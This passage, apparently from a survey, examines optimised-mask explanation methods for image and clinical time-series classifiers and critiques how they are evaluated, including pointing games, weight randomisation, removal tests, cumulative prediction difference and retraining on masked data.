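For the mortality model, choosing 149 of the 1,488 readings takes about 694 bits. If V is 100 times σ², a query conveys at most 3.3 bits, so we need at least about 210 queries. If V equals σ², a query conveys at most half a bit, so we need almost 1,400. The approximation k · log₂(d/k) would give 495 bits, which is too low because the approximation is accurate only when k is a tiny fraction of d.

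The weak point is the noise. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so σ² is zero and the formula sets no limit. Karakaya and Ercetin therefore also count any difference between the model and the linear formula as noise, and they describe the resulting C as a worst-case lower bound. But an impossibility result needs an upper bound, because if a query can convey more than the calculated C, failing to meet the calculated limit doesn't prove that the explanation is impossible.

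The limit needs no assumption about noise when a service returns only "death" or "survival". Each query then conveys at most one bit, so no method can tell all sets of 149 readings apart with fewer than 694 queries. By contrast, a gradient returns 1,488 numbers at once, and for a linear model a single gradient reveals every contribution. The limit therefore applies to output-only methods and not to the searches of 2017 and 2021.

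Karakaya and Ercetin tested the theory on artificial models with 12 features, of which 2 mattered. There are only 66 possible pairs, so an exhaustive method could test them all. It began to succeed at close to the predicted number of queries. A sparse regression like LIME's needed more queries, and an ordinary regression like KernelSHAP's needed the most. So for a range of query numbers, the outputs contained enough information to identify the two features, but the usual methods failed to do so.

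With interactions between features added and the noise removed, both regressions still made errors, even where the linear part was fairly strong. More precise outputs can't fix these errors, because the fitted formula has no interaction terms.

In another test, they fixed the budget at 300 queries and divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more regions. The "model" added up the brightness of the face, with some noise. The recovered map matched the face well while the number of regions stayed well below 150, but the match collapsed as the number of regions approached 300. They present this as the limit that their theory predicts. A simpler explanation is that they used a regression with one unknown per region, and 300 equations can't determine more than 300 unknowns. Either explanation supports using large regions when the budget is small. RISE does this by drawing only 49 random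 cells for a picture of 50,176 pixels.

### Networks that predict masks

All these methods start from scratch for each new input. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network that takes in a picture and a class and outputs a mask. During training, they apply each mask to the picture, run the fixed classifier on the result and use the gradient of their hybrid objective to adjust the mask network's weights. The classifier must therefore be differentiable, but it isn't needed to produce masks once training is over.

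They trained one such network for each of three classifiers, on 250,000 ImageNet pictures. The first part is a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise objects, with its weights frozen. It produces a coarse grid of features, and the network weakens the positions that don't match the requested class. Further layers then enlarge the grid step by step and add finer detail from earlier layers.

In the first attempts, the requested class was always the correct one, so the network learned to ignore the request and mark the main object in every picture. Dabkowski and Gal therefore requested a false class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases, which made an empty mask the best response.

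Once trained, the mask network produces more than a hundred masks per second on an ordinary graphics card, fast enough for video. It is about as complex as a ResNet-50, so a mask takes roughly as much computation as one run of such a classifier, while a 300-step search takes 300 runs with gradients. In one training pass over the 250,000 pictures, the 70% with a correct class need two classifier runs each, one for the kept part and one for the rest. Those 350,000 runs would be enough for 300-step searches on about 1,170 pictures, and training may take several passes. A mask network is therefore worth training for a hospital that explains every prediction, but not for an engineer with ten puzzling cases.

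Dabkowski and Gal see another benefit in using one network for all pictures. A search can fit its mask to the peculiarities of a single picture, including adversarial patterns, but a network that has to work for every picture can't do this as easily. Their masks are sharper than those of 2017. But a shared network can also miss real peculiarities. If a classifier usually recognises dogs by their faces but relied on the grass in one picture, a network trained on typical cases may mark the face anyway.

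The sharp outlines are also ambiguous evidence of which regions a classifier relies on. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 look very similar, which could be because the two classifiers rely on the same regions or because all three mask networks contain the same pre-trained ResNet-50, which can locate a dog without any help from the classifier under study. Another danger is that the classifier can identify the class from the shape of the predicted mask itself.

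*Beyond Sufficiency* uses a mask network for time series, where the same trade-off applies. A network trained on one hospital's patients may predict poor masks for patients at another, and a new version of the risk model needs a new mask network. If the model is still available, some poor masks are easy to detect by running it once on the masked input to see whether the prediction holds. If it doesn't, a search for a better mask can start from the predicted one.

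## How can we tell whether a mask is right?

Running the model once on the masked input shows whether a mask meets its objective. But a mask can pass this check only because the replacement values happen to support the prediction, or because the search found a quirk of the network. Going beyond this check is hard. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that with real data, nobody knows which features matter to the model. They also note that how well a method finds the relevant features depends partly on the model, since a badly trained model may not use them.

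### Editing the picture

Fong and Vedaldi compared saliency methods by measuring how small a region they had to blur to suppress a prediction. They scaled each method's map to run from 0 to 1, kept everything above a cut-off, drew the tightest box around what remained, blurred the box and ran the classifier again. For each method, they looked for the smallest box that suppressed the class probability by 80, 90, 95 or 99%, where 100% is the drop from blurring the whole picture. For example, if the probability is 0.9 for the original and 0.1 for the fully blurred picture, 80% suppression means a probability of 0.26. On average, their own masks gave the smallest box at all four levels.

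The test blurs the whole rectangle, so a method can't score well with just a fine pattern. But using boxes also penalises any map with two separate strong regions, since the box has to include everything between them. More seriously, the masks came from a search for small regions whose blurring lowers the same probability that the test measures, so we should expect them to score best.

A further test partly answers this objection. Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks to zeros and ones and used them to hide parts of 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a constant colour, noise or blur. The class probability fell quickly with all three, so the marked regions matter under other replacements too. Hiding a random region of the same size would show how much of the drop depends on location.

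Editing an image by hand can settle individual cases. In the chocolate-sauce picture, for example, blurring showed that the spoon mattered more than the jar. This test is better evidence than the mask's own score because a plain box drawn by a person is unlikely to trigger a quirk of the network. However, it only measures the effect of blurring, and only for the two regions compared.

Fong and Vedaldi also tested masks on pictures where the cause of the prediction was known. They added a pattern too faint to see that made the classifier give a wrong label, then searched for a mask for that label. Blurring the marked regions made the original label the top prediction again in 40.6% of 5,000 cases. This is consistent with the masks locating the pattern, but blurring any part of a fine pattern weakens it, so the test also needs a comparison with blurring a random region.

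### Pointing at the object

Many papers compare saliency maps with objects that people have outlined. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map for a class lies inside an object of that class. Fong and colleagues ran it on 4,952 pictures from the VOC dataset and about 50,000 from COCO, with two classifiers. The table gives the percentage of hits.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
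|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Masks of 2019 | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Contrastive excitation backprop sends a signal for one class back through the network's layers. The masks come first in only one of the four columns, and whether they beat Grad-CAM on VOC depends on the classifier. VOC is also an easy test, because always pointing at the centre scores 69.6% without using the model.

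The scores also measure a map built from several masks, rather than any single mask. A mask of zeros and ones has no highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four different areas and blurred the sum. The resulting map is highest where the masks overlap, and combining them differently could give a different score.

A miss is also hard to interpret, because the outline shows where the object is, not what the classifier used. If the outline for "chocolate sauce" includes only the jar, a mask that correctly marks the spoon counts as a miss, while a program that finds jars without consulting the classifier scores a hit. Fong and Vedaldi didn't expect their deletion masks to do well on this test, because the masks are meant to find a smallest part or a misleading association. On COCO the masks scored 37.5%, above the gradient but below ordinary occlusion at 44.5%.

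Asking for a box instead of a point introduces another arbitrary choice, the cut-off used to turn the saliency map into a box. Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes from saliency maps for about 50,000 ImageNet pictures. With a fixed cut-off on the map's values, the masks had an error rate of 44.0% and the gradient 46.0%. With a cut-off at a multiple of each map's average, the gradient did better, with an error rate of 41.7% compared with 43.2% for the masks.

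### Randomising the model

A method could do well at pointing even if it ignored the trained model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and seeing whether the saliency map changes. A map that stays the same can't explain anything the network learned. Fong and colleagues note that some methods based on back-propagation fail this check.

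Fong and colleagues randomised VGG16 progressively, from its last layer back to its first, and searched for new masks along the way. The masks became very different, but the paper shows this only with example pictures and gives no measure of the change.

Masks also change when the model doesn't, so it would help to measure how much they change. In the experiments with SEAMS, the masks from two searches on the same transformer with different random seeds shared 62% of the area that either mask marked. The change after randomising the weights has to be clearly larger than this variation before it counts as evidence that the masks depend on the weights. Even then, the check can only reject a method, because a procedure that marked a different random disk for every network would pass it without explaining any prediction.

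The randomisation check needs an extra step when a network predicts the masks. Dabkowski and Gal's mask network doesn't use the classifier after training, so randomising the classifier wouldn't change the masks. One would have to train a new mask network on the randomised classifier and compare its masks with the originals.

Crabbé and van der Schaar did not run such a check on Dynamask. They suggest designing consistency tests for time series as future work.

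### Growing the mask

For 98.45% of the ImageNet pictures, the score never falls as the mask grows. Fong and colleagues take this as a sign that the network accumulates evidence steadily.

This test is easy to pass. Every additive model passes when the threshold is 100% of the original score and the search always finds the best set of each size. In such a model, each feature adds a fixed amount, possibly negative, to the output. The search adds the most helpful features first, so the score rises until only harmful features are left, then falls to the original score. It can't start falling before it first reaches the original score, because it would then keep falling and end below it.

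A failure means that either the search missed a better mask or the features interact. But success doesn't show that the masks mark the right pixels, since disks of increasing size around the centre of a photograph might often pass too.

### A rerun that reversed the ranking

With artificial data, a researcher can choose which inputs determine the label and score each mask by how well it identifies them. The best-known such test for masks on time series uses series with a hidden state. Such results can be fragile, and Enguehard repeated this experiment in 2023 after finding faults in the original code.

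| Method | Precision, 2021 | Precision, 2023 | Recall, 2021 | Recall, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.711 | 0.70 | 0.763 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.918 | 0.78 | 0.454 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57 | 0.920 | 0.20 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.932 | 0.50 | 0.438 |
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.866 | 0.45 | 0.393 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.421 | 0.60 | 0.549 |
| Enguehard's learned replacement | – | 0.885 | – | 0.781 |

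In 2021 Dynamask had the highest precision. In Enguehard's rerun it came eighth out of ten, while LIME moved from near the bottom to the top. The differences are far too large to be chance, since the standard deviations for Dynamask and integrated gradients are about 0.02. Enguehard attributes them to "a few issues" in the original implementation and cites three entries in its public list of faults, but doesn't describe them in his paper.

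The rerun also undermines the claim that integrated gradients mark 87% of the inputs at a cut-off of 0.5. Only a third of the inputs are relevant, so marking 87% of all inputs gives a precision of at most 0.38. Lower cut-offs mark at least as many inputs, so their precision can't exceed 0.38 either. Even with perfect precision at every cut-off above 0.5, the average precision across all cut-offs would be at most 0.69. The average in the rerun is 0.918, so integrated gradients can't have marked 87% of the inputs at 0.5 in that run.

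Dynamask still has the higher recall, but this kind of recall rewards values close to 1. Enguehard's main comparison doesn't include the ranking measures AUROC and AUPRC, so it doesn't show whether Dynamask or integrated gradients ranks the inputs better. Enguehard's method also does best on recall, mask information and mask entropy. These all favour sharp masks, but the method also has higher precision than Dynamask, which is a real improvement on this test.

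*xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that generates artificial series with known relevant stretches, offers some better measures. One is the share of a method's total score that falls on relevant inputs. In the function that added up squares, occlusion with zeros gives every irrelevant input a score of 0, so its share would be 100% despite the recall of 0.14. This measure needs to be used with another, because a mask that marks only one relevant input also gets 100%. The package can also correct ranking measures for the proportion of relevant inputs, which varied from 5% to 33% in the 2021 tests.

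### The rule behind the labels

A trained model may not rely on the inputs that generated the labels, as Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) also point out in *TIMING*, and better measures don't solve this problem.

Suppose the label is 1 exactly when x₁ is positive, and x₂ has the same sign as x₁ in 95% of the records. A network that uses only x₂ is right 95% of the time. The correct mask for this network marks x₂, but that mask has a precision of 0 when scored against the labelling rule. A method that guessed the labelling rule without running the network would have a precision of 1.

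High accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the network learned the intended rule. A direct check is to change one variable while keeping the others fixed. If changing x₁ never affects the output, x₁ is irrelevant to this network, even if the labels depend on it. In the series with a hidden state, one could change the third variable at times when only the second sets the label. If the network's output changes, marking the third variable in the mask is not a mistake.

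### Removing the marked readings

Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the highest-ranked readings in hospital records and measured how far the model's prediction moved. In this test, "accuracy" means agreement with the model's original prediction, so an accuracy of 0.99 means the model changed its answer for 1 patient in 100.

When Enguehard replaced the 20% of readings that each method ranked most important with the patient's average, accuracy stayed between 0.981 and 0.996. It was 0.990 for Dynamask and 0.981 for his own method, so hiding a fifth of the record changed the answer for about 1 patient in 100 with Dynamask and 2 in 100 with his method. The probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points with his method and only 0.02 with Dynamask. With five of the nine methods, hiding the supposedly most important readings slightly raised that probability on average.

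When zeros replaced the hidden parts of the input, accuracy ranged from 0.943 to 0.983. Enguehard's method lowered the probability of the predicted class by 10.9 percentage points, while no other method lowered it by more than about 1 point. When averages were used instead of zeros, all the methods looked weak.

Other data show the effect of the replacement even more clearly. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* compares Dynamask with TimeX, which explains a classifier using a surrogate model trained to imitate it. On one dataset, Dynamask's removal score was 0.816 when averages replaced the hidden inputs and 0.361 when zeros did. TimeX scored 0.852 and 0.454. Changing the replacement moved the scores by 0.455 for Dynamask and 0.398 for TimeX, while changing the method moved them by less than 0.1.

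A removal test can also be circular. In the mortality experiment, Dynamask's search and the test used nearly the same replacement, which gave Dynamask an advantage. Testing with replacements that no search has used reduces this advantage. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) describes a library that lets the user choose the replacement, draw it from a distribution, or add noise and repeat the test. But any replacement is still more similar to those used by some methods than by others, so a ranking that holds across several replacements is more convincing than a large lead with one.

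### Scores that match the objective

Image tests have the same problem even when the methods all replace hidden regions in the same way. The insertion score is the average class probability as regions are added to an empty picture in order of importance. The deletion score is the average as they are removed from the full picture, so lower is better. The search methods of Gu and colleagues look for regions that give a high probability when kept, and the insertion score averages that same probability.

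For ResNet-101, on pictures that it classified correctly, starting the greedy search from a TRACE mask raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. With another classifier, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. The searches maximised only the insertion score. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that the new rankings were better explanations.

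Circularity doesn't explain every difference in scores. Gu and colleagues also tested iGOS++, an optimised-mask method, on a model that answers questions about pictures. iGOS++ scored 0.775 on insertion and 0.754 on deletion, while the plain greedy search scored 0.931 and 0.371. The greedy search hadn't optimised deletion directly, so its large lead there is harder to dismiss as circular.

### Effects that cancel

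Jang and colleagues criticise removal tests for hiding all the selected readings at once. In the risk score where lactate adds 4, blood pressure subtracts 4 and heart rate adds 2, the total is 2. A method that ranks lactate and blood pressure highest has found the two largest effects, but hiding both leaves the score at 2 because they cancel out. Hiding heart rate and a reading the model ignores changes the score by 2, so a method that selects those two does better on the test.

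They propose hiding the readings one at a time and adding up the changes, a measure that they call cumulative prediction difference:

CPD = Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁

Here x_k is the record after removing the k highest-ranked readings, F gives the class probabilities, and the sum runs over the first K removals. If we compute the sum on the risk score itself, the first method gets 4 + 4 = 8 and the second gets 2 + 0 = 2.

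On the mortality model, the two measures give very different rankings:

| Method | Accuracy after hiding 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Enguehard's learned replacement | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, without sign | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
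| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

When integrated gradients keep their sign, the readings they select all push the prediction in the same direction, so the effects add up. Dropping the sign selects the readings with the largest effects in either direction, which moves the method from first to third place on accuracy and raises its CPD from 0.248 to 0.342. TIMING, Jang and colleagues' own variant of integrated gradients, has the highest CPD, but its lead over the unsigned version is only about one standard deviation.

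CPD tests something different from the old measure, though, rather than simply correcting it. A deletion mask is supposed to mark readings whose joint removal changes the prediction, so the right test is to remove them together. CPD evaluates a ranking, but a mask of zeros and ones doesn't rank the readings it marks, so if it marks 149, any choice of the first 50 is arbitrary.

Jang and colleagues warn that alternately removing positive and negative readings can also inflate CPD. A probability hardly changes when it is close to 0 or 1, and alternating can keep it in the middle, where each removal has a larger effect.

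### Labels in removal tests

Some removal tests measure how often the model is right instead of how much its prediction changes. *CoLaX* hides parts of the series and reports the classifier's AUROC, which depends on the true labels. Jang and colleagues object that such a test is more about the data than the model.

Suppose a faulty sensor reading causes the mortality model to give a healthy patient a high risk. A correct mask highlights that reading. Hiding the reading corrects the prediction, so the model's performance improves and the mask scores badly even though it identifies the cause of the error. Comparing the new prediction with the model's original prediction, rather than with the true outcome, avoids this problem.

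### Masks that carry the answer

A mask can also pass a test by encoding the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train one network to select features and another to predict from them. The two networks can learn to use the choice of features as a code. Suppose the selector keeps only hour 1 for patients it predicts will survive and only hour 2 for the others. The second network can then learn to read the predicted label perfectly from the position of the gap, even if the readings at both hours are noise.

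A search on a fixed classifier can't create such a code, because the classifier isn't trained on the masks. But the mask's shape may still reveal the class, as it can with predicted masks. One test is to apply a dog-shaped mask to an unrelated picture. If the classifier still predicts "dog", the shape contributes to the prediction.

Learned replacements can also pass information to the model. The simplest test is to set every mask value to 0 and run the model on the replacements alone. If the model still makes the original prediction, we can learn little from the mask about which original readings the model needs.

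### Retraining on masked data

One way to address the objection that masked inputs differ from the model's training data is to train a new model on masked inputs. *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the highest-ranked time points of each series and sets the others to zero, in both the training and the test data. It then trains new classifiers with four different architectures on this data and reports their average accuracy.

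However, the new classifiers can also learn from where the zeros are. If a method tends to mark early time points for one class and late ones for another, the classifiers can recover the class without using the values. Jethani and colleagues address this by training the evaluating model on random selections, whose positions carry no information about the label.

The retraining test also evaluates the new classifiers, not the one we wanted to explain. In the record with two identical readings, the original model used only x₁, so a mask that marks only x₂ is wrong. But a classifier trained on x₂ alone would be just as accurate, so the mask would get a perfect score on the retraining test. Retraining can show that the marked features contain enough information to predict the label, but not that the original model used them.

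### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and for a baseline. It is linear if its values for the sum of two models are the sums of its values for each. For sufficiently rich classes of models, such methods can be no better than random guessing for some questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a small change to a feature would affect the output.

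Optimised masks have neither property. Their values don't add up to a difference in output, and adding the masks for two models could give values above 1. The theorems therefore don't cover masks, but masks may still be unable to answer the same questions.

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 120 and the replacement is 80, so every blend lies between these two values. Suppose also that two models agree over this whole range, but above 125 the risk rises in one and falls in the other. The search gets the same outputs from both models, so it finds the same mask, and no one can tell from that mask what would happen at a heart rate of 130. Running the model at 130 answers the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend running the model repeatedly once the question is specific enough.

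### Who runs the comparisons?

Most comparisons of mask methods come from papers that propose a competing method, including those of Enguehard, Jang and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues. Their numbers may still be right, but each paper chooses the data, the measures and the settings for the other methods. For example, on the mortality model, Enguehard's method does best on all four measures in his own paper but much worse than integrated gradients on CPD, the measure that Jang and colleagues introduced.

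The results in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* have the same limitation, but they cover a range of artificial data with known relevant parts. Besides the datasets where integrated gradients beat Dynamask, they include LowVar, where Dynamask's AUPRC was 0.139 and TimeX's was 0.867. If the relevant part of those series varies little, as the name suggests, replacing it with a local average would leave it almost unchanged. Hiding it would barely affect the prediction, so nothing would lead the search to mark it. On SeqComb-MV, which has several variables, Dynamask scored 0.314 and TimeX 0.688.

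*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) examines Dynamask and Enguehard's method for hospital use. For two patients, the two methods' scores varied much less from one time step to the next than those of other methods, and rose as organ failure approached. According to the paper, this suggests that the masks could capture early trends. But part of Dynamask's steadiness may come from its penalty on jumps between time steps, and a recurrent model's short memory could explain the emphasis on recent hours. Enguehard found that hiding the last 12 hours made his mortality model predict survival for every patient it had previously predicted would die, so even a rule that always marks the last 12 hours would look persuasive. A comparison should include a simple rule like this to show how much searching for a separate mask for each patient adds.
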